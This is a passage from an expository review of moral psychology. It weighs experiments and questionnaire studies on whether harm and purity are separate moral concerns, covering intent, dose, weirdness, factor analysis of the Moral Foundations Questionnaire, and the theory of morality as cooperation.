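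Among the 241 people in the first experiment, deliberate harm received an average rating of 6.68 and accidental harm 2.05, a difference of more than four and a half points. The difference was only 1.8 points for incest (6.03 versus 4.24) and 1.0 for taboo food and drink (6.29 versus 5.28). Psychologists call this the intent-by-domain effect, because the importance of intent depends on the domain, or kind, of wrong. Even in this experiment, people judged accidental incest much less harshly than deliberate incest, although critics have sometimes described the finding as if intent made no difference to judgments of impurity.

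Young and Saxe found the same pattern in three more experiments. One had 80 participants and used stories about a named character instead of "you". Another had 320, but a separate group of 80 made each kind of rating, so only 80 people rated wrongness. The last had 160. The effect's partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that it explains after setting aside what the other factors explain, ranged from .05 to .23.

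Young and Saxe collected the additional ratings in the 320-person experiment to rule out other explanations. Participants might have found incest more upsetting than poisoning, for example, or doubted that anyone could commit it unknowingly. The two stories did not differ significantly in how upsetting participants found them or in how much control, knowledge and intent participants attributed to the person. But with about 20 people rating each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

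The 160-person experiment also bears on whether people who call accidental incest wrong only mean that it is disgusting, because participants rated both. They found incest more disgusting than harm but not significantly more wrong, and intent changed their ratings of its wrongness more clearly than their ratings of how disgusting it was. Disgust and condemnation are therefore at least partly separate. This fits the dyadic proposal in *Harm mediates the disgust-immorality link* that disgusting acts come to seem wrong because people perceive them as harmful.

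Young and Saxe also tested failed attempts, where the intent is bad but no harm or incest occurs. A failed attempt to harm somebody scored 6.00, almost as high as a successful one. But a person who slept with a stranger while wrongly believing that they were siblings scored only 4.20, compared with 6.40 for deliberate incest. In a follow-up, the partner really was a sibling, but a fire alarm interrupted them in time. This scored 5.65, although neither attempt ended in incest. People seem to judge attempted incest partly by how close it came to actual incest, whereas they judge attempted harm mostly by intent. These comparisons used only the allergy and sibling stories, and the first experiment on attempts spread 177 people over eight versions, about 22 each.

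Young and Saxe suggest two reasons why the mind might work this way. Rules against harm may help people predict who will hurt them, and a person's intentions are a good guide to that. Rules about food and sex may mark who belongs to the group, or protect people from contamination, and a contaminated meal is dangerous whether or not anyone meant to eat it. Young and Saxe acknowledge that both suggestions are speculative. They also think all moral judgments may share some common computation, so they do not claim to refute every kind of monism.

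Sweetman and Newman (2020), in *Replicating different roles of intent across moral domains*, repeated the named-character experiment in a preregistered study of 400 people and found the effect again, so it is not a fluke of small samples. But they used the same stories, so the flaws in those stories also affect the replication.

### Better-matched stories

People usually do impure things to themselves and harmful things to others, which is a flaw in comparisons of the two. In 2013, Alek Chakroff and two colleagues, including Young, wrote stories in which people harmed or defiled either themselves or somebody else. The intent-by-domain effect still appeared among 331 participants, but its partial eta squared was .04, lower than in any of the 2011 experiments.

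The stories still described quite different situations, such as closing a door on someone's fingers and serving someone dog meat. Parkinson and Byrne matched theirs more closely in 2017. In one, a person pours a glass of either horse medicine, which is poisonous, or horse urine. They found no significant effect, but they had only 22 participants.

Kupfer, Inbar and Tybur (2020), in *Reexamining the role of intent in moral judgements of purity violations*, made a more thorough attempt. They argued that some of the original purity stories contained more than one wrong. In the dog story, for example, the character's partner has frozen their dead pet to eat it. The accidental version changes only what the character believes the meat is, so participants may have been condemning the partner. They also pointed out that the law often considers intent when judging disgusting acts. Hawaii's law against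 defecating in public, for example, covers only people who do it intentionally or knowingly, and exempts anyone with a medical reason.

Kupfer and colleagues wrote 14 pairs of everyday stories, all with a possible victim. In one pair, Jason bakes a birthday cake with flour that contains either weevils or bits of glass. He either notices and carries on or doesn't notice, and his guests eat the cake. Among 237 Americans, knowing that the act was an accident lowered the wrongness rating by 2.85 points for the harmful acts and 2.33 for the disgusting ones. The difference of about half a point was not statistically significant (p = .079), and the researchers concluded that intent matters equally for both.

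That conclusion does not follow, because an experiment can fail to detect a difference that exists. Sweetman and McManus (2026), in *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent*, calculated that an experiment with 14 stories has at most a 25% chance of detecting a small effect, however many people take part. The stories are themselves a sample, and adding participants does not correct for a few unusual stories.

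Sweetman and McManus therefore kept the 14 stories and wrote four new variations on each, for a total of 70 stories. They recruited 234 people and analysed the answers of 226. The intent-by-domain effect was statistically significant, with a Cohen's d of 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.41). The effect of intent was more than four times as large, at 1.18.

The table shows how much innocence lowered wrongness ratings in the main experiments, all of which used seven-point scales. The figures for Sweetman and McManus come from their estimates of the average effect of intent (2.14 points) and of the difference between domains (0.49).

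| Experiment | People | Reduction for harm | Reduction for impurity | Impurity as a share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young and Saxe, incest | 241 in all | 4.63 | 1.79 | 39% |
| Young and Saxe, taboo food and drink | 241 in all | 4.63 | 1.01 | 22% |
| Young and Saxe, incest, named character | 80 | 3.85 | 1.78 | 46% |
| Young and Saxe, incest, with tests of other explanations | 80 | 4.50 | 1.25 | 28% |
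| Young and Saxe, incest, with disgust ratings | 160 | 2.99 | 0.99 | 33% |
| Kupfer and colleagues, everyday acts | 237 | 2.85 | 2.33 | 82% |
| Sweetman and McManus, everyday acts | 226 | 2.39 | 1.90 | 79% |

The last two rows nearly agree, although one paper reported an effect and the other reported none. Sweetman and McManus also reanalysed the earlier data with an ordinal model, which does not assume that the step from 0 to 1 on a rating scale is as large as the step from 5 to 6. The effect then became significant (p = .04). They had not planned this analysis, and the confidence interval came close to including zero, so their own registered analysis is better evidence.

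It is less certain whether the remaining difference is big enough to matter. Sweetman and McManus chose 0.2 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth caring about. Their first analysis gave an 84% probability that the true effect is larger than this, and the ordinal version gave 95%.

The everyday stories also leave out sex, although most of the original evidence came from incest. Kupfer and colleagues excluded it because people may condemn sexual acts for reasons unrelated to contamination, and Sweetman and McManus based their stories on the same set. The difference shrinks when the stories are about weevils and farting in lifts, but it might still be large for incest. These experiments can't show whether it shrank because the stories were better matched or because the subject changed.

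One result from the new stories is hard for harm monists to explain. Participants rated the impure and harmful acts as equally harmful, to within 0.02 of a point on average, but gave less weight to intent when the act was impure. If only perceived harm and intent mattered, acting by accident should have excused both kinds of act to the same degree.

In a result more favorable to dyadic theory, people rated the same outcome as more harmful when somebody had intended it, which looks like dyadic completion. But in the earlier experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, people also found intentional acts grosser, so the effect is not specific to harm.

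### One system or several

Sweetman and McManus think their findings rule out sealed modules, since intent mattered a great deal in both domains. They do not think the findings favour pluralism over monism, because the results fit both a mind with loosely separate moral modules and "a single moral-cognitive system with domain-dependent modulation". In such a system, one process would take in who acted, what they intended and what happened, and would give intent more weight in some situations than in others.

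Kupfer and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Mental states* that people weigh a wrongdoer's beliefs and intentions according to the advantages and disadvantages of doing so in the situation. The weight they give to intent should then vary within each domain as well as between domains. If it varied as much between theft and assault as between assault and incest, the line between harm and purity would have no special importance. Comparing one average for harm with one for purity cannot test this, because averages hide the variation within each domain.

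Modulation also makes monism too easy to defend, because a harm theorist who can adjust the weight of intent for each kind of act can fit any result unless she says in advance what determines the weight. Pluralists have a similar problem. Sweetman and McManus note that researchers have formal models of how people combine cause and intent when they judge harmful acts, but have little idea what rules a purity system would follow. Saying that intent counts for less in purity judgments describes a result but doesn't explain how a separate system would produce it.

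Brain imaging has not settled the matter. As Sweetman and McManus recount, Chakroff and colleagues scanned 23 people in 2016 while they judged 24 harmful and 24 impure acts. The right temporoparietal junction, a region behind the ear that people use when thinking about what others believe and intend, was more active for the harmful acts. Its pattern of activity distinguished deliberate from accidental harm, but not deliberate from accidental impurity. A 2019 study of 29 people largely repeated these findings. The findings match the ratings, but they come from the same sort of stories, and with so few people, failing to find a pattern is weak evidence that none exists. On the larger question of whether each moral foundation has its own activity in the brain, Hopp and colleagues reported in 2023 that judgments of harm, purity, fairness, authority, loyalty and liberty produced some shared activity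 and some that was unique to each. Their stories also differed in severity, so the unique activity may partly reflect how bad the acts were. A single system that weighs considerations differently for different acts should also produce both shared and unique activity.

### A drop or a teaspoon

The size of an act, like the intent behind it, could matter differently in the two domains. Stealing a thousand dollars seems worse than stealing ten, but people may not think that eating a lot of human flesh is much worse than eating a little.

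In *Dosage Distinguishes Impurity From Harm*, Rottman and Young (2019) proposed that people judge impurity by whether any trace of it is present. They based the idea on how people think about contamination. For example, most people would dislike wearing a sweater that once belonged to an unsavoury person, even after a thorough wash. If moral judgments of impurity work similarly, a small violation should seem nearly as bad as a large one.

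To test this, they wrote pairs of violations and used the same words to vary the amount in both. In one pair, a person starves a goat or has intercourse with one, either "once" or "frequently". In another, a person throws a small or large rock at a farm animal, or eats a small or large amount of flesh from a corpse. The table gives the results on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Experiment | People | Extra wrongness of the larger harm | Extra wrongness of the larger impurity | Effect sizes (d) |
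|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person saw one version of each act | 177 | 14.6 | 4.2 | 0.44 and 0.14 |
| Each person saw both versions | 81 | 12.0 | 2.9 | 0.37 and 0.09 |
| New acts involving very small amounts | 168 | 9.4 | 4.4 | 0.27 and 0.12 |

In their preregistered third experiment, Rottman and Young varied physical quantities. Chris pricks a colleague with a knife and draws a drop or a teaspoon of blood, while Bill pours a drop or a teaspoon of sterile urine into a colleague's drink. The gap between harm and impurity was smaller than before but still significant.

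These results look hard to reconcile with the finding that incest judgments depend more on outcomes than harm judgments do, but both could hold if people care a lot about whether incest actually happened and much less about how many times. Rottman and Young had considered the possibility that when people care less about intent, they care more about the outcome, but their data showed the opposite.

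Even when the words match, the amounts may not matter equally. A large rock can kill a farm animal that a small rock would only startle, but a larger piece of a corpse does no more damage to anyone living. A harm theorist can therefore say that a larger dose raises condemnation only as far as it raises perceived harm, and that it raises perceived harm less in the purity stories. Rottman and Young collected harm ratings in their second and third experiments, but in the analyses they describe, they averaged those ratings over the small and large versions of each act, so the analyses cannot show whether the dose changed perceived harm.

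Rottman and Young's analysis of individual acts gave inconsistent results. In the second experiment, the more impure people thought an act was, the less its size mattered (a correlation of −.69 across 16 acts). In the third, the correlation was only −.12. Rottman and Young advise caution about the stronger correlation. They also point out that size mattered somewhat for impurity in every experiment, so the difference between harm and purity may be one of degree.

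A replication in five African countries is good evidence that the effect isn't peculiar to Americans. Basnight-Brown, Wagge and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of harm and purity transgressions in Africans*, found that participants also judged severe harms to be worse than milder ones and were less sensitive to severity when the act was impure. The interaction was significant (b = −4.63, p < .01). Severity had a smaller effect than it did among Americans, and the African participants rated every act as more wrong. The researchers sampled only people living in cities and used moral issues that American psychologists had chosen. They recommend that future studies include issues that African societies consider important.

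### Impure or just weird?

Gray and Keeney raised the best-known objection to all these comparisons in a 2015 paper, *Impure or Just Weird?* They asked people about the acts that psychologists usually use in these studies, and found that the impure acts were stranger and less severe than the harmful ones. For example, rinsing your mouth with urine is much stranger than poisoning a co-worker, and much less serious. Differences between the domains might therefore come from strangeness and severity rather than from a separate moral concern.

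Gray and Keeney re-examined an earlier finding by Uhlmann and Zhu that people judge impure acts more leniently than harmful ones but think worse of the character of whoever commits them. Once they took strangeness and severity into account, an act's strangeness predicted judgments of character better than its impurity did. This makes sense, since someone who does something very strange probably differs from other people in ways that might be worrying.

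Differences in severity between the harmful and impure acts do not explain the main results on intent and dose. Young and Saxe's participants gave fairly similar ratings to deliberate incest and deliberate harm, and Rottman and Young found no overall difference in wrongness between their harmful and impure acts.

Weirdness does not seem to explain the intent effect either. If strange acts distract people from a wrongdoer's intentions, intent should matter less for strange impure acts than for ordinary ones. Kupfer, Inbar and Tybur tested this with 401 British participants, who each read one story. Some stories described mundane acts, like the weevils, and others described strange acts like those in earlier research, such as eating a pet dog. Innocence lowered the rating by 2.94 points for the mundane acts and 2.66 for the strange ones, and the difference was not significant (p = .589). With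 ten stories of each kind, the study could have missed a small difference, but it would probably have detected one as large as the gap Young and Saxe found between harm and purity.

Sweetman and McManus asked participants how weird each act was. Participants rated the impure acts as weirder, as Gray and Keeney would expect, but adjusting for weirdness barely changed the intent-by-domain effect, from 0.27 to 0.26. The adjustment is imperfect because deliberate acts, such as farting on purpose in a crowded subway car, also seemed much weirder than accidental ones. Weirdness is therefore partly a consequence of intent, and adjusting for it may remove some of what the researchers wanted to measure. The adjustment also lowered the probability that the effect exceeds 0.2 from 84% to 60% in the first analysis, though the probability was still 96% in the ordinal version.

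The dose effect has had no such test. Rottman and Young matched their harmful and impure acts for severity but deliberately not for weirdness. They drew on Jesse Graham's reply to Gray and Keeney, *Explaining Away Differences in Moral Judgment* (2015), and on other work suggesting that atypicality is part of impurity, because people often find acts impure when they seem unnatural. If so, comparing only equally weird acts would remove part of impurity from the comparison, much as comparing only equally painful acts would remove part of harm.

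Graham's point is reasonable for acts such as sex with a chicken carcass, where the strangeness is hard to separate from the impurity. It is less convincing as a general defence, because some impure acts, such as spitting on the pavement, are disgusting but too common to be weird. Pluralists who treat weirdness as part of purity also need to explain why a moral foundation that supposedly evolved to protect people from disease would include it.

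A monist could explain the dose effect by arguing that doing something weird even once reveals most of what there is to know about a person, so doing it again reveals little more. Rottman and Young found some evidence against this in a pilot study, where the size of an act affected judgments of character about equally for harm and impurity. But the pilot was exploratory, and an experiment that varied weirdness and dose separately would be more informative.

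### What counts as purity

Critics also doubt that "purity" names one thing. Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2023), in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, list acts that researchers have used to represent it: sex with a sibling, selling your soul, pouring urine over yourself, keeping an untidy home, and wearing mismatched clothes on purpose. They count 215 articles in moral psychology that used the term between 2005 and 2019. They conclude that psychologists define purity so poorly and measure it so inconsistently that nobody should use it to explain moral judgment or political differences.

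The experiments on intent and dose used different kinds of acts as purity violations. Young and Saxe used incest and taboo food. Kupfer, Inbar and Tybur used only acts involving germs and bodily waste. Rottman and Young included using heroin, drawing graffiti on churches and making a monkey embryo's genome slightly more human. Graffiti damages somebody's property and heroin can kill, so a harm theorist could easily count both as harms. When two of these studies reach different conclusions about purity, the conclusions may be about different things.

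Purity may still have some unity as a concept. Young and Saxe found that innocence excused incest and taboo eating to a similar extent, with no significant difference, although the two acts have little in common apart from being called impure. But nobody has shown that the same is true of sacrilege or mismatched clothing.

Breaking up purity would not necessarily help monists. If it turns out to be a mixture of incest avoidance, fear of contamination and respect for sacred things, each could reduce to perceived harm, or they could be several independent processes where moral foundations theory proposed one. To find out, researchers would have to run the intent and dose tests on each concern separately, with enough stories of each kind to tell the concerns apart.

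## Questionnaires and ethnographies across cultures

When psychologists compare harm with purity, their results depend on which acts they choose. Researchers can also study how many moral concerns people have by asking many people what they care about and seeing which answers correlate. Most of the evidence for a particular number of foundations comes from such questionnaires. Pluralists also rely on ethnographies, the accounts anthropologists write after living in a society, because a questionnaire covers only the concerns its designers thought of.

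### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis is a way of inferring hidden quantities, called factors, from correlations. For example, pupils who do well in algebra tend to do well in geometry, and pupils who do well in French tend to do well in Spanish. If marks in algebra are only weakly correlated with marks in French, a statistician might explain the results by two unobserved abilities, one mathematical and one linguistic. An item's loading on a factor shows how strongly the item is related to that factor.

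Researchers can derive the grouping of items from the correlations, or they can specify in advance which items belong to which factor and check how well that model reproduces the correlations. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which all the items are unrelated, and the RMSEA measures the error that remains. By a common rule of thumb, a model fits well if its CFI is above .95 and its RMSEA is below .06.

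Comparing countries also requires measurement invariance, which means that the questionnaire works the same way in each country. The same items have to group together, and a given increase in a concern has to raise the answers by the same amount. Comparing national averages further requires that people who care equally about something give the same answers wherever they live. If an item about obeying one's elders is a platitude in one country and a political slogan in another, people in the two countries who care equally about authority will answer it differently.

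### The first questionnaire

Jesse Graham and his colleagues published the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in 2011. For half of its 30 items, participants rate how relevant a consideration, such as whether some people were treated differently from others, is when they decide whether something is wrong. For the other half, they rate their agreement with statements such as "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed". Each of the five foundations has six items.

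Agreement with that purity item is not clear evidence against harm monism. People who agree seem to accept that an act can be wrong without a victim, but the item asks about a general principle, and they may still be picturing disgusting acts that do hurt people.

The scores largely match what the theory's proponents expected. Atari and colleagues report that people who score high on care tend to be more empathetic, and that people who score high on purity attend religious services more often and are more easily disgusted. A five-factor model also fitted the answers better than a one-factor model or a two-factor model that grouped the foundations into individualizing and binding, and researchers in several other countries found the same. But in all these studies the five-factor model fell well short of the usual thresholds for a good fit.

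A low CFI is poor evidence against five factors if answers to the questionnaire are only weakly correlated. The CFI measures how much better a model fits than one that treats the items as unrelated, and when correlations are weak, even a good model cannot improve on that by much. But the case for five factors then rests mainly on the five-factor model fitting better than models with one or two, and a model with more factors has more freedom to fit the answers.

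The original sample was also narrow. About 80% of the participants were from the United States, 87% were White, and all had found the questionnaire on a website because they wanted to learn about their own morals. Atari and colleagues cite a much more varied test, published in 2020, in which about 8,000 people at universities in 27 countries answered a 20-item version in an official language of their country. The two psychologists who ran it divided the countries into three sets of nine so that they could revise the model on one set and test it on the next.

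In all nine countries of the first set, the five-factor model gave a correlation above 1 between at least two factors. Such a correlation is impossible and usually means that the model has more factors than the answers can support. The psychologists then used the answers to decide how to assign the items, and only 10 of the 20 items went mainly with the foundation they were meant to measure. This looser model ran properly in six of the next nine countries, but only two of the last nine. When the psychologists required people with equal concerns to give equal answers across those six countries, the CFI dropped from .87 to .62. They concluded that they could not recommend the five-factor structure for comparing cultures.

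Part of the trouble may have been that the short version has only four items for each foundation. The samples in each country were also fairly small, and everyone answered the items in the same order, which can make neighbouring answers more alike. But two other questionnaires in the same survey, one on beliefs about how the world works and one on personality, had more consistent structures.

In *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (2019), Doğruyol and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion after pooling data from 30 societies into two groups, WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) and non-WEIRD. They found support for at least five factors in both groups, but the items had different loadings, so a score does not have quite the same meaning in each. Atari and colleagues object that two groups are too crude a division. Pooling gives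 larger samples, which makes a complicated model easier to estimate, but it also hides differences among the countries in each group.

None of these failures directly supports harm monism. Researchers who have found fewer than five factors have often found two. In Britain, for example, compassion and traditionalism seemed to account for the answers.

### The revised questionnaire

To replace the first questionnaire, Atari and colleagues wrote 116 new items and tested them on 3,360 people in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China. They then gave the best 50 to 3,902 people in 19 other countries, including Egypt, Japan, Kenya, Peru and Russia, and kept 36. They compared the old and new questionnaires by giving both to 1,410 people, mostly Americans.

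The new items are clearer and the six scales are more reliable. Fitted to all 19 countries together, the six-factor model had an acceptable RMSEA of .052, but its CFI of .896 fell short of the usual standard. Atari and colleagues call this a good fit. The fit is probably a little overstated, because they dropped 14 items that loaded on the wrong factors and then tested the remaining items on answers from the same people. This is normal practice in designing a questionnaire, but it means six factors emerged partly because the researchers kept items that produced them.

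Five of the six scales passed the test for comparing national averages. Purity failed because about 40% of the values that have to match across countries differed, and the accepted limit is 25%. The worst item, that the human body should be treated like a temple, is more closely related to authority than to purity. The two items that measure the purity factor best are about chastity and virginity. The purity scale therefore largely measures sexual traditionalism, which is only a small part of what psychologists have called purity.

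Purity shows the largest cultural differences. On a scale from 1 to 5, Egyptians averaged 4.19 and the Irish 2.51, and countries that differed more from the United States culturally tended to have higher purity scores (r = .43). The gap between Egypt and Ireland is so large that faulty questionnaire items probably don't explain all of it, but its exact size means little.

Splitting fairness into equality and proportionality has better support. People's scores on the two correlated at only .21 on average, so each accounted for about 4% of the variation in the other. The correlation ranged from −.04 in Belgium, where it was indistinguishable from zero, to .47 in the United Arab Emirates. People on the left scored higher on equality and people on the right scored higher on proportionality. All six equality items are about sharing out money, resources or rewards, and most of the proportionality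 items are about pay and merit. The result shows that someone's view of equal incomes is a poor predictor of her view of rewarding hard work, but it is less clear that the mind has a separate moral foundation for each view.

### One rule and two factors

Even a perfect factor analysis would not show how many rules people use when they judge. Suppose everybody follows a single rule, which is to condemn an act in proportion to the harm they see in it. People differ only in how quick they are to see harm to persons and harm to sacred things, such as gods, souls or temples, and these two tendencies are independent.

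A questionnaire has three items about persons and three about the sacred. Each answer is the sum of the relevant tendency and random noise, both of which have a variance of 1, so the variance of an answer is 2. Two answers about persons share the tendency but not the noise, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is .5. An answer about persons and an answer about the sacred share neither, so their correlation is 0.

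One factor cannot produce this pattern. In a one-factor model, the correlation between two items is the product of their loadings. An item about persons and an item about the sacred can correlate at 0 only if one of them has a loading of 0, but then that item could not correlate at .5 with the other items of its own kind. Two uncorrelated factors reproduce the correlations exactly, with each item loading .71 (the square root of .5) on its own factor. The average of each set of three answers would have a reliability of .75, above the usual minimum of .70. A psychologist might reasonably report finding separate foundations of harm and purity, although everybody in the example applies the same rule.

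Factor analysis misses a rule that everyone shares, because it works from differences between people. For example, if a country taxes all income at 20%, but people's wages and rental income vary independently, a factor analysis of their tax bills will find two factors even though there is only one tax rate.

Researchers can just as easily make the opposite mistake and infer one moral concern where there are two. Suppose people have two unrelated rules, one against hurting others and one against impurity even when it hurts nobody, and strict parents instil both, so that the strength of each rule in a person depends entirely on how strict her upbringing was. All six answers are then the same quantity plus noise, every pair of items correlates at .5, and one factor accounts for all the correlations.

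If things other than upbringing have a small influence and the strengths of the two rules correlate at .9, items of different kinds will correlate at .45. The table shows how much variance the two largest dimensions account for in each case. Six items have six units of variance in total, and a common rule is to keep only dimensions that account for more than one unit.

| Case | Correlation within a kind | Correlation across kinds | First dimension | Second dimension | Factors found |
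|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule, two independent perceptions | .50 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Two rules, same upbringing | .50 | .50 | 3.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Two rules, strengths correlated at .9 | .50 | .45 | 3.35 | 0.65 | 1 |

A pluralist can object that the first case is not really monist. If people need a separate process to notice harm to the sacred, then there are two processes, and the common rule only adds up their results. This objection is fair, and it again raises the question of how broadly to define "harm". But a monist can answer that one process for perceiving harm could work with different beliefs about what can be hurt, just as one sense of sight takes in both faces and landscapes. Questionnaires cannot settle whether there is one process or two. The example does seem realistic in one respect, since research on assumptions of vulnerability has found that people differ in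 how vulnerable they think the divine is.

### One cluster in most countries

The second kind of mistake could affect the most monist-looking result in the revised questionnaire. Atari and colleagues also analysed the six scores as a network, in which each foundation is a point and the lines between points show how closely two scores are related once the other four are held constant. In American data, care and equality formed one cluster and the other four foundations formed another, roughly the old division between individualizing and binding concerns. But in 16 of the 19 countries they found a single cluster. The exceptions were Ireland, New Zealand and Peru. (One sentence in the paper counts four exceptions but names only these.)

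This counts against the idea that people everywhere divide morality into individualizing and binding concerns. It does not follow that morality has one source, because people who tend to agree with any questionnaire item would produce the same pattern, and all 36 items are worded so that agreeing means endorsing the foundation. The national averages give some reason to suspect that habits of answering affect the results. Japanese participants had the lowest averages of all 19 countries on care, equality, proportionality, loyalty and authority. It is more likely that many of them avoid the top of a rating scale than that they care less than everyone else about almost everything. Tests of invariance cannot detect this, because a habit that lowers every answer equally leaves the relations between the items unchanged.

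Atari and colleagues also identified the foundation most strongly connected to the others in each country's network. It was authority in 14 of the 19 countries, loyalty in Argentina, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, equality in Belgium and proportionality in Morocco. They take this variation to support pluralism. However, authority came first in most countries, and with about 200 people in each, some of the exceptions may be due to chance.

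Care was not the most central foundation anywhere, but this is little evidence against harm monism, because the care items are about compassion for people who suffer, which is much narrower than perceived harm. A harm theorist would expect perceived harm to influence the answers on all six scales. It is difficult to see what pattern in the network would refute harm monism, so the network is of little use for deciding between the theories.

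### From principles to particular judgments

Since moral foundations theorists trace moral judgments to quick intuitions, asking people to reflect on what matters to them is an odd way to measure the foundations. Someone who thinks of himself as a conservative may call respect for authority important because other conservatives do, yet react to actual disrespect much as a liberal does.

Two political scientists tested this in 2022 with 1,598 people in Britain and 2,375 in the United States. They used short descriptions of 74 wrongs, each violating one foundation, and showed participants two at a time. One pair might be a man who lies about how many days he has taken off work and a man who leaves his dog out in the rain as a punishment. Participants said which was worse, or that they were about the same. From these comparisons, the researchers estimated how severe each wrong seemed, much as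 chess ratings are calculated from who beats whom.

Liberals and conservatives ranked the wrongs similarly, and even people at opposite ends of the political spectrum gave strongly correlated rankings. The differences on care, loyalty and authority were in the direction moral foundations theory predicts, but they explained very little. In a second experiment, 2,321 Americans compared items from the first Moral Foundations Questionnaire in the same way, and their rankings differed much more by politics. Liberals and conservatives therefore seem to differ more in what they say about their principles than in their reactions to particular wrongs.

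These results probably understate political disagreement, because the psychologists who wrote the descriptions deliberately left out openly political subjects and particular social groups. Liberals and conservatives may agree about a man who leaves his dog in the rain and still disagree about immigration. Purity mattered more than people's stated principles suggest. Participants judged degrading acts about as bad as cruel or unfair ones, and worse than disloyal or disobedient ones, though the researchers acknowledge that their examples of impurity may have been unusually bad.

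The foundation a wrong belonged to explained 38% of the variation in its severity in Britain and 31% in the United States. The rest depended on the particular act, which is consistent with any sensible theory, since some acts of cruelty are much worse than others. The researchers did not ask how harmful each act seemed, so they could not test whether perceived harm would explain more.

The first questionnaire also relies on the assumption that people who rate a concern as relevant treat it as a moral matter. In *Values in Context*, Teas, Hanson and colleagues (2025) examined this in five studies with 3,327 participants. For four issues, they measured moral conviction, the degree to which people see their attitude as based on morality. If liberals base moral judgments on care and fairness, and conservatives also on loyalty, authority and purity, then the link between rating a foundation as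 relevant and moral conviction should differ between the two groups. Some political differences appeared, but they varied by issue and often did not match the theory's predictions.

Teas and colleagues suggest that the theory predicts which side people take better than it predicts whether they see the question as moral. They also suggest that some foundations, such as authority, may reflect convention more than morality, much as dyadic theorists argue about respect. If so, authority, which was the most central foundation in 14 countries, may partly measure attachment to custom.

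### Three ways of talking about right and wrong

Ethnographers avoid some of these difficulties because they can record concerns that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire. Richard Shweder's three ethics, of autonomy, community and divinity, came from this kind of work. They are based on different views of a person, respectively as an individual with preferences and rights, as the holder of a position such as wife or caste member, and as someone with a soul that she can degrade.

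People can describe the same act in all three ways, so these are not separate lists of forbidden acts. The Brahmin son who breaks the rules of mourning, for example, may be hurting his father, neglecting a duty and spreading pollution. Someone who counted only the reasons people give would find several moral concerns here, even if only one of them led people to condemn the act.

This evidence poses a problem for both theories. Haidt holds that people mostly produce reasons after they have judged. If he is right, the three ethics describe how members of a culture justify their judgments more than how they reach them. Likewise, when harm theorists cite an informant who says that a soul will suffer, the informant may be justifying a judgment already made.

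### Morality as cooperation

Oliver Scott Curry, an anthropologist at Oxford, argues that anthropologists lack a unified theory of morality and that one can be based on cooperation. According to his theory, morality as cooperation, moral rules are solutions to recurring problems of social life. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others do, shows that there are several such problems. People who share genes can gain by helping one another, and people who want to act together need to coordinate. People who exchange favours risk being exploited by those who do not return them. Rivals for the same thing can avoid a harmful fight by displaying strength, giving way, dividing it or leaving it to whoever had it first.

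Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, derived seven types of moral rule from these problems and looked for them in ethnographies of 60 societies, chosen to represent the world's main regions. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources and recorded each time a paragraph presented one of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad.

| Behaviour | Times described as good | Societies where it was described as good |
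|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 214 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 151 | 43 |
| Bravery | 101 | 32 |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 35 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 9 |
| Respecting property | 218 | 54 |

Of the 962 cases, 961 were positive. The exception comes from Chuuk, a group of Pacific islands, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed the thief feared no one. Curry and colleagues interpret this as one kind of cooperation, respect for displays of strength, overriding another. That may be correct, but under their theory, people can condemn a cooperative act whenever it gets in the way of some greater cooperation, which would make most counterexamples easy to explain away.

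The near-unanimity is impressive, but the method made it more likely. Coders could count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. Two of the researchers, who knew the hypothesis, coded all the paragraphs first. An independent coder who did not know it then coded the 1,426 paragraphs they thought relevant. The two sets of codes agreed only moderately. For dividing disputed resources, the agreement was little better than chance, because the independent coder had also counted ordinary sharing. The three then discussed every discrepancy until they agreed. But the coders never disagreed about whether a paragraph was positive or negative, so the main result is probably sound.

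The low count for fairness does not mean that most societies lack it, because ethnographers had not set out to record these rules, and Curry and colleagues found more of them in societies with more written material. They could not measure how strongly people held each value, or what people did when values conflicted. They had the impression that societies ranked the same values differently, with family ahead of the group in some places and behind it in others.

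In a comment published with the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom points out that a search for seven behaviours cannot show that morality contains nothing else. He gives sex as an example. People outraged by a man who has sex with a pig are hardly worried that he is a bad cooperator. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban add that some moral rules prevent mutually beneficial deals. Many people object to the sale of kidneys, for instance, and Smith and Kurzban think the real reason is a belief that the body is sacred.

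Curry and colleagues reply that many sexual rules will turn out to be products or by-products of cooperation. They don't explain in detail how, though one attempt at an explanation is the theory of moral disciplining, which holds that people condemn indulgence because they think it weakens self-control. Curry and colleagues also deny that harm is a basic moral concern. In their view, people condemn assault because it is uncooperative, approve of punishment and self-defence because these support cooperation, and are indifferent to the harm rivals do each other in some contests. They say disgust likewise becomes moral only when it helps to solve a problem of cooperation, such as keeping corpses from spreading disease.

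This explains better than a theory that mentions only agents and victims why people accept some harms. But almost every violation on Curry's list has a plausible victim, such as a neglected child, a betrayed group or the owner of stolen goods. Harm theorists can therefore accept the ethnographic findings and say that people condemn these acts because they see someone getting hurt. The researchers did not record whether the people described in the ethnographies believed that anyone was harmed. Coding the same archive for taboos, and for any beliefs about whom each taboo protected, would provide more direct evidence on the dispute.

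Dyadic theorists claim that one mental process produces moral judgments, whereas Curry and colleagues, who propose the theory of morality as cooperation, claim that morality serves one function. As Bloom notes, their paper does not describe the processes that lead a person to a judgment. In their reply, they predict several innate adaptations, each dealing with a different kind of cooperation. This makes them pluralists in psychologists' terms, even though they think the adaptations share a function.

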